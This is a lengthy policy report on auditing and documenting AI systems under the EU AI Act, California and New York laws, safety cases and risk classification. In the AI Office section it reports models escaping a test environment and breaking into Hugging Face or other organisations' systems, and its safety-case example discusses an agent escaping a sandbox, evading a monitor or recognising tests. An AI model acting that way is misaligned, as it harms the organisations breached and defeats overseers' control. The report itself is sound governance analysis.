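The holder of an Annex VII certificate has to tell the notified body before making any change that could affect the system's compliance or purpose. The notified body then decides whether to supplement the certificate or require a new assessment. This applies to improvements too. A new model could classify emotions more accurately on average but less accurately for people over 70, so the old test results wouldn't show whether it complies.

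Under internal control, the provider decides for itself whether a change is a substantial modification. If it is, the provider has to repeat the three checks and sign again. If the provider wrongly decides that it isn't, nobody outside has to hear about the change, and the declaration still looks valid. Changes that the provider planned in the original assessment don't normally count as substantial, but a plan as vague as "regular model updates" shouldn't exempt a change.

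An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate remains valid even if the company replaces version 4.0, because it covers the company's management system. At the next annual visit, auditors might sample the replacement and check that somebody approved it, or they might sample another change instead. A voluntary certificate for an AI system should identify the version it covers and list the changes that would invalidate it. Without those details, a buyer can't tell whether the certificate applies to the product on offer.

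All these arrangements depend on the provider knowing about the change. When a provider uses a model over the internet, the supplier may be able to alter it without changing its name. The hiring company could reduce this risk by using a fixed version, contractually requiring notice of changes, and rerunning a small set of test applications every week to see whether the rankings differ and need investigating.

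### When the audited company pays

Companies usually choose and pay the notified bodies and other certifiers that assess them. Jacobs and colleagues report that scholars have criticised the AI Act for entrusting assessments to private bodies hired this way. A certifier that fails too many clients may lose business to a less strict one.

Under the Act, a notified body must be independent of the provider and may not offer it consultancy. It must tell other notified bodies when it refuses a certificate, so a rejected provider can't easily hide the refusal from the next one it approaches. A national authority can withdraw a notified body's designation. In the voluntary market, the general standard for certifiers requires them to wait at least two years before certifying a management system they advised on. These rules address obvious conflicts of interest, but certifiers still want repeat business.

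Evidence from pollution control suggests that misreporting can be a serious problem when companies choose and pay their own auditors, and that different rules can reduce it. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), by Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, describes a two-year experiment with industrial plants in Gujarat, India. Plants normally chose and paid their own auditors, who tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the true level was higher. For some plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central pool and had others repeat some of their measurements. These auditors reported far fewer false passes, and the plants then polluted less.

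The experiment changed several things together, so it can't show how much the payment alone mattered. Smoke is also easier to remeasure than the fairness of a hiring tool, on which two honest auditors may disagree. The AI Act adopts only part of the Gujarat approach, and only for systems under the AI Office. For those systems, the Commission chooses the notified body, but the provider still pays it directly. Having the Commission choose removes much of the body's incentive to please the provider, since a lenient body can't count on getting the same client again. For other assessments under Annex VII, the provider chooses and pays the notified body, and the Act doesn't require anyone to repeat a sample of that body's tests.

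## What must developers of the most capable models document, and for whom?

Notified bodies and Annex IV files cover systems with a stated purpose, but the language model inside version 4.0 of the hiring software has none. Its developer may sell the same model to hospitals, banks and schools, and can't foresee most of the products customers will build with it. Authorities would have almost no basis for classifying the model if they judged it only by its intended use.

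The EU AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks competently and become part of many systems. The European Commission's *Recital 101* gives the main reason their developers must write documentation. Companies that build on a model need to understand it to make their products work and to meet their own legal duties.

Stricter rules apply to models with systemic risk. Under the definition reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex XI*, this risk comes from a model's most powerful capabilities, has a significant impact on the EU market, and can spread at scale through the products built on the model. To identify these models, the law takes the computing power used in training as a first, rough measure. Unlike a faulty hiring tool, which harms the people who apply through it, a model that can plan cyberattacks could harm people who have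 never used any product built on it.

### The file that every model needs

Under the Act, the developer of a general-purpose model writes a technical file for authorities and a separate set of information for companies that want to build on the model. Annexes XI and XII list the minimum contents.

| Information | For authorities (Annex XI) | For companies building on the model (Annex XII) |
|---|---|---|
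| Tasks, acceptable uses, architecture, size, licence | Yes | Yes |
| What a customer needs to integrate the model | Yes | Yes, including software versions and the maximum length of inputs |
| Training data | Type, origin and cleaning, and also the amount, how the developer chose it, and checks for bias | Type, origin and cleaning |
| Main design choices, and the reasons for them | Yes | Not listed |
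| Computing power and energy used | Yes | Not listed |
| Test results | Yes, under Article 53 | Not listed |

The supplier would tell the hiring company where the training data came from, but it might not say whether it looked for bias against older people, or what it found. The European Commission's *Annex XII* has no heading for either. The hiring company could still ask, because the European Commission's *Article 53* requires the information to give customers a good understanding of the model's capabilities and limitations and enable them to comply with the Act. The supplier could answer that it has never tested how the model ranks job applicants, or that the details are a trade secret.

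The European Commission published the Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to these duties, in July 2025. It includes a Model Documentation Form that combines both lists. Each entry shows whether it is for the AI Office, national authorities or customers, so the developer can keep one document and give each reader the relevant parts. Developers who sign the Code's transparency chapter also agree to keep old versions for ten years and normally to answer customers' requests within 14 days. The deadline would help the hiring company more than the form does, since a slow supplier could otherwise delay the company's own file for months.

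Developers of free and open-source models don't have to write either set of documents if they publish the model's parameters, architecture and instructions for use, unless the model has systemic risk. Every developer, including those with open models, must have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content.

No one has to check the technical file before a general-purpose model goes on sale. The developer keeps it up to date and hands it over if the AI Office or a national authority asks. The model gets no CE marking or certificate. Annex XI lets the file's contents vary with the model's "size and risk profile", but doesn't specify how much documentation a larger or riskier model needs.

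### The Framework and the Model Report

For models with systemic risk, Annex XI also requires a detailed description of how the developer evaluated the model and what it found, how it attacked the model to find weaknesses, and how the software components fit together. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models, Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) sets out two further documents that cover the developer's wider duty to assess and reduce risk.

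The Safety and Security Framework describes how the company handles systemic risk in all its models. It sets out risk tiers, the safeguards needed at each tier and the criteria for deciding that a risk is acceptable. It also estimates when the company will have a model that exceeds the highest tier its models have reached so far, and gives the assumptions behind that estimate. The Model Report applies the Framework to a particular model and explains why the company thinks it can release that model.

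Suppose a company's Framework has two tiers for cyberattacks. At tier 1, a model makes a skilled attacker faster, and at tier 2 it can break into a poorly defended network by itself. The company promises to release a tier 2 model only to customers whose identity it has checked. If the Model Report describes a successful tier 2 attack in testing and the model is open to everyone, an assessor can see the problem without a theory of cyber risk. But the company chose the tiers. If it had defined tier 2 as breaking into a well-defended network, it could have released the same model to everyone without breaking its own rules. The Code requires the company to justify its tiers, so an assessor can at least dispute the justification.

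The company has to assess the Framework at least once a year, and sooner if there is good reason to think it no longer works. The assessment includes a list of the times the company didn't follow its Framework, with the reasons. This list would be among the most useful documents for an auditor, although a company will leave out any breach it overlooks or prefers not to count.

The Framework must also name who is responsible for risk. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (October 2026) interprets this part of the Code, which distinguishes four responsibilities: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance that the management works. An auditor can use the allocation to decide whom to interview and to check whether the person who vouches for a safeguard is also responsible for the release date.

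| Document | Who receives it under the Act or the Code | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|
| Technical file (Annex XI) | AI Office and national authorities, on request | Nothing required |
| Information for customers (Annex XII) | Companies building on the model | Nothing required |
| Summary of training content | Everyone | All of it |
| Safety and Security Framework | AI Office, unredacted, within five business days of the company confirming it | A summary, if needed to assess or reduce systemic risk |
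| Model Report | AI Office, unredacted, normally by the time of release | A summary, on the same condition |

The Code makes the level of detail proportionate to the systemic risk, so a developer doesn't have to repeat an assessment that still fits. Following the Code isn't conclusive evidence of compliance, whereas following a harmonised standard creates a legal presumption of compliance. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI are among the signatories, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* Meta declined to sign in 2025. A company that doesn't follow the Code has to show the Commission that it complies by other adequate means.

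### What has the AI Office done with its powers?

The AI Office has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test models, order a company to reduce a risk, and restrict or recall a model. It can also impose fines. WSGR Data Advisor (2026), a law firm's blog, gives the same maximum fine for these breaches as for most others under the Act. For the previous year the Office relied on technical discussions with developers, and the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* says these are still its first choice.

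Formal requests nonetheless followed within weeks. Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI developers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the first came on 24 August and that developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions. Borak (2026) reports that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received requests.

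The Commission asked companies how they protect their models from theft, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with the evaluators' advice, and how they monitor use after release, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. It also wrote to developers who hadn't published the summary of their training content or had ignored informal questions about copyright. A company that doesn't answer a first request can receive a second, and risks a fine if it still doesn't answer.

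The hardest case concerns events that happened before any release. During the summer, OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three organisations. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), citing Euronews, reports that the AI Office sent both companies requests after finding the documents they had volunteered insufficient. In November the Commission asked for more information, including the number of incidents, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had since changed (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

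Formal investigations could open in December or January, according to a Bloomberg report summarised in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Commission's spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the replies.

Legal experts doubt that the Act covers these incidents. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market, and both incidents happened during tests. However, the Code's signatories accept that they should assess risk throughout a model's life, including before release. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* also covers some internal uses, where the risk is that a model gets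 around human oversight. If the experts' doubts are correct, the AI Office's right to see documents is weakest for the period when the most alarming recent incidents took place.

Those incidents also support the Code's point that information which might explain a serious incident is often scattered and may have been overwritten by the time the company notices. A developer therefore has to decide what to log before it knows what will go wrong.

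### California and New York

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has applied since 1 January 2026. According to the technology site TensorFeed, it covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations and places the heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. New York's RAISE Act is due to apply from 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would bring it closer to California's law, and the duties of large developers are now similar in both states.

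| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Written and published | A framework for managing catastrophic risk, and a transparency report with each new model | A safety framework, largely on California's pattern |
| Reported to the state | Critical safety incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury; regular summaries of risks from internal use | Safety incidents within 72 hours |
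| Kept | Unredacted versions of published documents, for five years | Largely follows California |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

California law requires large developers to summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk in a transparency report, give the results and explain how far outside evaluators took part. It doesn't require them to use outside evaluators. The law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so the state's attorney general can sue a company whose published framework describes safeguards it doesn't use. To win, the attorney general would have to find out what the company does in practice.

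New York's legislature originally passed a stricter rule on records. It would have required developers to record their tests in enough detail for an outsider to repeat them, and to keep those records for as long as the model was in use and five years afterwards. Aligning the two laws removed this requirement, although auditors often lack such records.

The EU and California require developers to give their main documents to different readers. In the EU, the AI Office gets the whole Framework, while the public may get a summary or nothing. In California, developers publish the framework with any redactions and don't have to send the state a full copy. The contents overlap enough that a company can write one document for both. OpenAI did so in May 2026, and METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework* (2025) combined the two sets of requirements in a draft for an imaginary developer.

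### System cards

A system card is a report that a developer publishes with a new model. It grew out of the model card, but also covers the safeguards around the model, attempts to make it misbehave, and the developer's reasons for releasing it. SB 53 lets developers include the required transparency report in a system card, so a document that began as voluntary can now also meet a legal requirement.

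Anthropic's *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5* (September 2026) shows how a card can connect a test to a decision. Anthropic has two risk thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, a lower one for help with known kinds of weapons and a higher one for help with new kinds. It treated Opus 5.5 as having reached the lower threshold. Readers can look up what the company promised to do at that threshold and ask whether it did.

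A finding that a model is below a threshold is less informative. In November 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not reached the higher threshold for biology. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Zvi Mowshowitz agreed, but doubted that such tests would give advance warning of a sudden jump in ability. A card can report every result accurately and still be wrong about the danger if the tests miss it.

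### Safety cases and how to attack one

Readers of a system card often have to work out how the results support the decision. A safety case makes that connection explicit by dividing its overall safety claim into smaller claims and giving evidence for each.

Suppose a developer wants its staff to start using a new AI agent. It claims that the agent won't break into another organisation's computers over the next three months. It argues that the agent runs on machines with no internet connection, and that a separate program stops the agent if it tries to get round this restriction. As evidence, the developer offers an inspection of the network and a trial in which the agent took none of the 200 tempting opportunities to escape that testers gave it.

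A reviewer can point out that zero escapes in 200 trials is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true rate of up to about 1.5%. If three months of work produced 1,000 equally tempting opportunities, the evidence wouldn't rule out 15 attempts. The developer could reply that ordinary work offers fewer temptations, but it would then need evidence about ordinary work.

The developer's reasoning may be flawed even if its figures are accurate. Suppose it estimates that each of the two barriers fails 1% of the time and multiplies the figures to get a combined risk of 1 in 10,000. This is correct only if the barriers fail independently. If the same administrator's password can switch off both, the true risk could be close to 1 in 100. The reviewer might also ask whether the agent recognised the trial as a test, or whether staff can copy its code to a computer with a connection.

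Finally, the claim may be true but too narrow. It doesn't cover damage to the developer's own computers, and it expires after three months. The developer must show that the system is safe enough, so a reviewer who finds a gap doesn't have to prove that an accident will happen.

Older industries have learned that a long safety case can hide careless thinking. After an RAF Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing 14 people, Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger. The people who prepared it had largely assumed that an aircraft with decades of service was safe anyway. An AI company that has already announced a release date could easily make a similar assumption about its model.

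OpenAI introduced safety cases in 2026, after eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported in August that the company was rewriting its safety rules. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI describes a review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before release. The earlier review is the more important change, because a safety case written just before release would come too late to prevent damage by an agent that employees were already using.

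The reviewers in OpenAI's published rules have been insiders. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, a group of company leaders called the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects them, and a board committee oversees the decisions. The August rewrite may have changed these roles. If safety cases follow the same route, the people who accept the argument will work for the company that wants to release the model, so someone outside should also read the full case. The four independent assessors that OpenAI signed up in November are obvious candidates, and the level 2 audits that Brundage and colleagues propose would include safety cases.

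### Are published documents enough?

There is a good case for relying on publication rather than audits. Anyone can read a public document, including rival engineers and critics who don't depend on the developer for work, and they may notice a mistake that a hired auditor missed. Readers also don't have to trust an intermediary. Each outsider given access to a model's inner workings is another person a spy could steal them from. California has so far chosen publication. Its governor vetoed a bill in 2024 that would have required yearly independent audits, and SB 53 doesn't require them.

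Brundage and colleagues answer that public documents rarely give the exact conditions of a test or show whether the company softened or withheld a bad result. To limit the security risk, they suggest measures such as letting only a few members of an audit team see the most sensitive material, on the company's premises and under a strict confidentiality agreement. Companies already give financial auditors access to their accounts, and hired hackers access to their networks, on similar terms.

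Brundage and colleagues seem to be right about the documents, since the AI Office found in its first months that what OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered was insufficient. Even with a legal right to unredacted files, the Office still relies on what the developer writes. In an open letter described by Uuk, three civil society groups, joined by two members of the European Parliament and several researchers, point out that the most demanding duties depend on companies' own declarations. They want the EU to be able to independently check claims about computing power and test results. OpenAI has backed two California bills on independent safety assessment and standards for AI auditors, so at least one of the companies that outsiders would examine supports the idea.

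Published documents can show what a company has promised and embarrass it if the promises are weak, but checking whether it keeps them requires access to logs, unreleased models and staff. The strongest arrangement is for an auditor to see this evidence and publish a conclusion that the company can't rewrite.

A dispute at OpenAI shows that access to staff is harder to arrange than access to files. On 9 October 2026 the company announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. According to the Associated Press, Korbak reported being told that the problem was how Korbak had communicated with METR, the outside evaluator, and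 replied that talking to METR was part of the job. The three also wrote that they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. OpenAI maintains that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

The public record doesn't show who is right. A company can legitimately discipline people who mishandle secrets, even if they meant well. But employees who can't tell which conversations with an evaluator are allowed will probably say less, and the evaluator may never learn what it missed. Companies and evaluators could reduce this problem by agreeing in writing before the work starts on what staff may disclose and who decides in doubtful cases.

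## Who decides how risky a system is, and what happens when they are wrong?

A system's risk class determines which documents an auditor can ask for, and in most schemes the class is chosen by the organisation that would have to write them. It usually has to choose before it has much evidence, and it knows that a low class means less work. The law firm Gowling WLG warns businesses that classification under the EU AI Act determines their compliance burden, the cost of deployment and sometimes whether they can use a system.

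| Scheme | Who chooses the class | Outsiders who check a low class before use |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, uses listed in Annex III | Provider | None |
| Canada's directive | Department that will use the system | None at Level I |
| FDA's two documentation levels | Manufacturer | FDA reviewer |
| New York City's hiring law | Employer | None |
| Compute thresholds for the largest AI models | Developer, from its own figures | None |

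It makes sense to ask developers first how risky a system is, since nobody else knows it as well. Under most of these schemes, though, nobody else assesses the risk until something goes wrong.

### Leaving the high-risk class under Article 6(3)

An AI system whose use is listed in Annex III of the EU AI Act is high-risk by default. Article 6(3) lets the provider exempt it if at least one of four conditions applies. The examples below adapt the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) to hiring.

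| Condition | Might be exempt | Still high-risk |
|---|---|---|
| The system performs a narrow procedural task | A tool that converts CVs into a standard format | A tool that labels CVs "useful" or "less useful" |
| It improves the result of a completed human activity | A tool that tidies the wording of a recruiter's finished assessment | A tool that proposes a different candidate |
| It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing a human assessment unless a person properly reviews it | A tool that reports unusual rejection patterns for someone to review | A tool that works out new criteria from past decisions and reassesses applicants |
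| It performs a preparatory task for an assessment | A tool that finds the employment rules relevant to a vacancy | A tool that recommends whom to interview |

A provider can't exempt a system that profiles people, meaning one that automatically uses personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as reliability or performance at work. Version 4.0 of the hiring software evaluates how well each applicant suits a job, so it stays high-risk. A less obvious example from the Commission is a system that looks for inconsistent hiring decisions. It is high-risk because it profiles the interviewers by evaluating their personal characteristics in the process.

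The Commission wants providers to read the four conditions narrowly. Adding a person who approves each result doesn't by itself lower a system's risk class. Splitting the system into harmless-looking parts doesn't either, because under the draft, parts that together influence a decision count as one system. The CV converter is probably not exempt if it feeds version 4.0's ranking.

Under the draft, a provider that meets a condition also doesn't have to show separately that harm is unlikely. The exemption depends on the system's intended task, and nobody has to measure how well the system does it. Suppose a fault makes a separate CV converter drop any job without an end date. Applicants' current jobs would disappear, so recruiters would think that people in work were unemployed. The converter would still seem to perform a narrow procedural task, and its provider could exempt it without comparing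 the converted CVs with the originals.

### The record an exempt system leaves

Under Article 6(4), the provider must document its assessment before the system goes on the market and give it to an authority on request. According to the draft guidelines, the record should contain:

- the system's intended purpose
- why that purpose falls under Annex III
- which of the four conditions applies, and why
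- why the system doesn't profile people.

All four items are arguments about purpose, and none requires test results. An authority could use the record to find a mistake in the provider's reading of the law, but the record would give it no evidence of the missing jobs.

The provider must also register the exempt system in the EU's database, where customers can look it up. The Commission proposed dropping this duty, but lawmakers kept it and shortened the entry. The 2026 amendments, as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, deleted two items, including a short summary of why the provider considers the system exempt. The public entry must still name the condition for exemption, such as "narrow procedural task", but without the provider's reasons, a researcher or a rejected applicant has little to dispute.

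National authorities can reassess a system and order the provider to meet the high-risk requirements. They can also fine the provider if they find that it misclassified the system to avoid those requirements. They can compare the provider's record with its advertising, because the law defines a system's intended purpose partly by its sales materials. According to the European Commission, excluding high-risk uses in the terms of service isn't enough if the provider's examples or marketing promote those uses.

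Providers have had to plan without final guidance. The guidelines were due by 2 February 2026 (Bollard, King and colleagues, 2026, *High Risk AI System Guidance Published*), but the European Commission published only a draft, on 19 May. The consultation on the draft closed on 23 July. Secure Privacy, a compliance software vendor, reports that the Commission promised a final version by the end of 2026. Even that version won't be binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act.

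### How often is the class unclear?

In March 2023, when the Act was still a draft, the German organisation appliedAI published the best-known attempt to classify real systems, *AI Act: Risk Classification of AI Systems from a Practical Perspective*. It examined 106 AI systems used in ordinary business functions such as marketing, accounting and human resources, and found that 18% were clearly high-risk, 42% were clearly low-risk and 40% were unclear. The share of high-risk systems in the sample could therefore have been from 18% to 58%, while the Commission had expected 5% to 15% across the market.

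The 40% figure can't be applied to today's law, because the sample wasn't representative of the market and lawmakers hadn't yet agreed on the present Article 6(3). The final text and the Commission's examples probably settle some of those cases, but they also require new judgements, such as whether a task is "preparatory" or already part of the assessment.

Even modest doubt about a system's risk class matters when the provider settles it and benefits from choosing the lower class. Suppose 100 systems are divided as in the appliedAI review, and a quarter of the 40 unclear ones are in fact high-risk. If every provider with an unclear system chose the lower class, 10 of the 28 high-risk systems would lack the full documentation they should have.

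### The Boeing 737 MAX

The Boeing 737 MAX is an example of the harm a wrong risk class can cause. Investigators later reconstructed how Boeing had chosen the class for MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System), a function in the aircraft's flight control software. When a sensor indicated that the nose was too high relative to the airflow, MCAS pushed it down by moving the stabiliser, the small horizontal wing on the tail.

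Boeing had to rate how bad it would be if MCAS pushed the plane's nose down when it shouldn't. For normal flight it chose "major", two steps below "catastrophic", because it expected pilots to notice the movement and counter it within seconds. Indonesia's National Transportation Safety Committee, which investigated the first of two crashes, explained in its 2019 final report that this rating meant Boeing didn't have to carry out a failure modes and effects analysis of the function, or a fault tree analysis, which works backwards from an accident to the faults that could cause it. Either might well have drawn attention to MCAS's reliance on a single sensor at a time.

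Boeing tested its assumption about pilots in a simulator, but the US National Transportation Safety Board found in 2019 that these tests produced the stabiliser movement without simulating a failed sensor. A real sensor failure would also have set off several other warnings, which the pilots would have had to interpret at the same time.

MCAS could originally move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees each time, in unusual manoeuvres at high speed. In 2016, after flight tests, Boeing extended the function to low speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees, but the rating stayed at "major". According to the Indonesian investigators, the simulator tests behind the hazard assessment never included a case in which MCAS moved the stabiliser the full 2.5 degrees. The US Department of Transportation's inspector general reported in 2020 that Boeing hadn't sent the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA)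 certification documents describing the change. The FAA's flight test staff knew about it, but key certification engineers said they didn't.

False sensor readings made MCAS repeatedly push the nose down on two flights, one in Indonesia in October 2018 and one in Ethiopia in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

The original rating depended on the assumption that pilots would respond quickly, and it removed some of the work that could have tested that assumption. The rating was not careless by the standards of the time, because FAA guidance allowed manufacturers to assume this. A higher rating might not have prevented the crashes, since Boeing's own engineers would have done much of the extra analysis. The provider of a hiring tool makes a similar assumption about people if it rates the tool as harmless because recruiters will look beyond its suggestions.

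A change like the one to MCAS is also easy to make in AI software. A company might begin with an assistant that drafts replies to applicants, then let it send them, and later let it reject people who miss a deadline. Each change may take an engineer an afternoon, but the original risk classification covered only drafting.

### New York City's hiring audits

Since July 2023, New York City has enforced Local Law 144, which bars employers from using certain automated hiring tools unless an independent auditor has checked them for bias within the past year. Employers must publish a summary of the audit and tell candidates about the tool. The law covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human discretion, and employers decide for themselves whether their tools qualify. Under the city's rules, a tool qualifies if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than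 any other criterion, or uses it to overrule people's conclusions.

For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers and found audit reports from 18 and notices to candidates from 13. The 373 employers without audit reports may not have used such tools, may have judged that their use fell outside the law, or may have broken the law. The researchers couldn't tell which, and called this situation "null compliance". If employers don't have to record why they consider themselves exempt, no one can check their reasons.

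In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published a review of how the responsible city department had enforced the law. The department had received only two complaints in about two years. It had checked 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, but the Comptroller's auditors examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. These cases are only potential because the auditors faced some of the same difficulty as the students, but borderline cases alone can't explain so large a difference.

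A published audit might also miss version 4.0's problem with older applicants, because the law requires comparisons by sex, race and ethnicity but not by age.

Article 6(4) improves on New York's rule because a provider that exempts a listed use leaves a record and a database entry. But these duties apply only to a provider that accepts that its system falls under Annex III. A company that decides its software isn't for recruitment at all doesn't have to write down why, and an authority searching the database will find no entry for it.

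### Computing power as a stand-in for risk

Lawmakers classify general-purpose AI models mainly by the amount of computation used to train them, measured in arithmetic operations. The EU and California count these operations slightly differently.

| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | More than 10^25 operations | More than 10^26 operations |
| What counts | Computation meant to improve the model before release, including the main training run, fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data | The original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification |
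| Effect of crossing it | The law presumes systemic risk, though the developer can contest this | The model is a "frontier model" |
| Models below it | The Commission can designate them on other grounds | Outside the definition |

Compute is an attractive measure of risk because a developer can estimate it before training starts. It doesn't depend on a test, which the model might recognise or the developer might run badly. Until recently, the most capable models were also generally those trained with the most compute.

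On 4 December 2026 Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, were trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, co-founder Sam McCandlish attributed much of the recent progress to better algorithms and said outsiders had generally overestimated the computation involved. Since companies usually keep these figures secret, outsiders have no good way to check whether a model is above or below the threshold.

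Whether those models are regulated depends on how each law counts training compute. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a LessWrong forum post, reports that McCandlish's figure includes the training that follows the main run, such as reinforcement learning. That is close to California's method, so most of the 2026 Claude models appear to fall outside California's definition of a frontier model. The law probably still covers Anthropic, because it also imposes duties on any company that has trained even one model above the threshold, and a commenter on the same post thought that Anthropic's largest models had probably crossed it. But the law's requirement to publish a transparency report with each new frontier model wouldn't apply to the smaller models, however capable they were. Anthropic publishes system cards for its models anyway, but another company might not.

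The disclosure doesn't show that any Claude model falls outside the EU's rules, because the EU's threshold is ten times lower. The EU also counts the generation of synthetic data, and it isn't clear whether Anthropic's figure includes it.

A fixed computation threshold can stop covering models of the same ability as training methods improve. Suppose, for illustration, that better methods cut the computation needed for a given level of ability to a third each year. A model that took 2 × 10^26 operations in 2024 could then be matched in 2026 with about 2.2 × 10^25. The newer model would be just as able to help with a cyberattack, but California's definition would no longer cover it, while the EU's still would. An equally able model trained in 2027 would fall outside the EU's definition too.

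McCandlish acknowledged that a threshold of 10^26 can miss capable models, and argued that relying on it had left the break-in at Hugging Face outside regulation. According to IT之家, Anthropic has recommended 10^25 for large developers since June 2026. Anthropic expects this change to cover more of its own models than most competitors' models, because it believes it trains more efficiently. That makes the recommendation more credible than usual, although a lower threshold would also become outdated.

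Measures closer to ability also have flaws. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed that AI companies set common limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replies for Anthropic that loss is a useful research tool but does not account for reinforcement learning, the stage that teaches models to solve science problems and write code. A regulator using only loss could therefore put two models in the same class even if one was much better at breaking into computers.

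Compute works best as a first filter, as in the EU, where the Commission can also apply the stricter rules to a smaller model that turns out to be dangerous. But the Commission first has to find out about that model, and a developer below the compute threshold doesn't have to send the Commission a Model Report.

### Catching a class that is too low

One remedy is to require a minimum file, which could be short, for every system that affects people, whatever its risk class. For the CV converter, the provider would record its purpose and version, the source of its test documents, any complaints, and a comparison of perhaps 200 CVs before and after conversion. Anyone who read a few dozen pairs would notice that current jobs were missing. This evidence would also help classify the system, unlike another paragraph on why the task is procedural. Developers might fill in a compulsory short form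 as carelessly as many fill in model cards, so the form should require the results themselves, not a summary.

Outside review of low classifications would give developers a reason to classify their systems carefully. Authorities can't examine every exemption, but they could check a random sample. If providers registered 1,000 exemptions and 100 of them were wrong, a random sample of 50 would contain about five wrong ones. From those five, the authority could estimate that between 3% and 22% of all exemptions were wrong, which is far more than anyone knows now. About 95 mistakes would still go uncorrected, so authorities also need targeted checks, for example of systems whose advertising promises more than their registered purpose. Putting the summary of reasons back in the public database would let customers and researchers do some of this checking at little cost.

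The New York case shows that a second review can also fail. A city department found one problem where the Comptroller's auditors found 17, so anyone who relied on the department's review would be falsely reassured. Reviewers need to understand the systems and be able to ask for records that companies haven't published.

The least controversial remedy is to reclassify a system after an incident or a major change. Brundage and colleagues recommend that serious incidents and new releases trigger fresh reviews of the most capable AI systems, and the same rule makes sense for ordinary ones. It works better for changes than for incidents, because a provider knows when it is giving software more authority and can revisit the risk class before the change goes live. A new assessment of MCAS would have done some good at that stage.

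An incident can prompt a review only if somebody reports it. The AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents, but not providers that have judged their own systems exempt, so authorities may hear least about the systems most likely to be classed too low. Complaints won't make up for this in hiring, because rejected applicants rarely know that software was involved, let alone that it deleted their current job from their application. Extending the reporting duty to exempt systems would be a small burden for providers of harmless systems, because they would seldom have anything to report.

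The minimum file should come first among these remedies because the others depend on it. Without it, a reviewer has only the provider's argument to read, and investigators may not be able to tell how long a fault had existed.

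## What does documentation cost, and who should be allowed to write less?

Requiring even a short file for every system would add to the compliance costs that providers already complain about. Nobody knows how large those costs are, because the EU's high-risk rules don't apply yet. The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025), which accompanied its proposal to simplify the AI Act, acknowledges that there are "no reliable calculations" of them. The figures in the debate are forecasts, and many come from organisations that wanted either more regulation or less.

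### Why the estimates differ

In 2021, the Commission estimated that a company would spend at most about €10,000 for a high-risk system, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for verification in some cases. It estimated that documentation and the provision of information cost about €8,000 together. The €8,000 can't be treated as a share of the €10,000, because the €10,000 is for a company that already follows standard business procedures, and the €8,000 may not be.

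Mueller gave a far higher estimate the same year in *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years*, a press release by the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank. The press release also put the cost for a small or mid-sized company using one high-risk system at up to €400,000. CEPS (2021), another think tank, replied that the €31 billion seemed to come from misusing CEPS's own cost study. Mueller had probably applied the cost to all investment in AI, while the study assumed that only 10% of systems would bear it. Correcting that alone would reduce €31 billion to about €3 billion.

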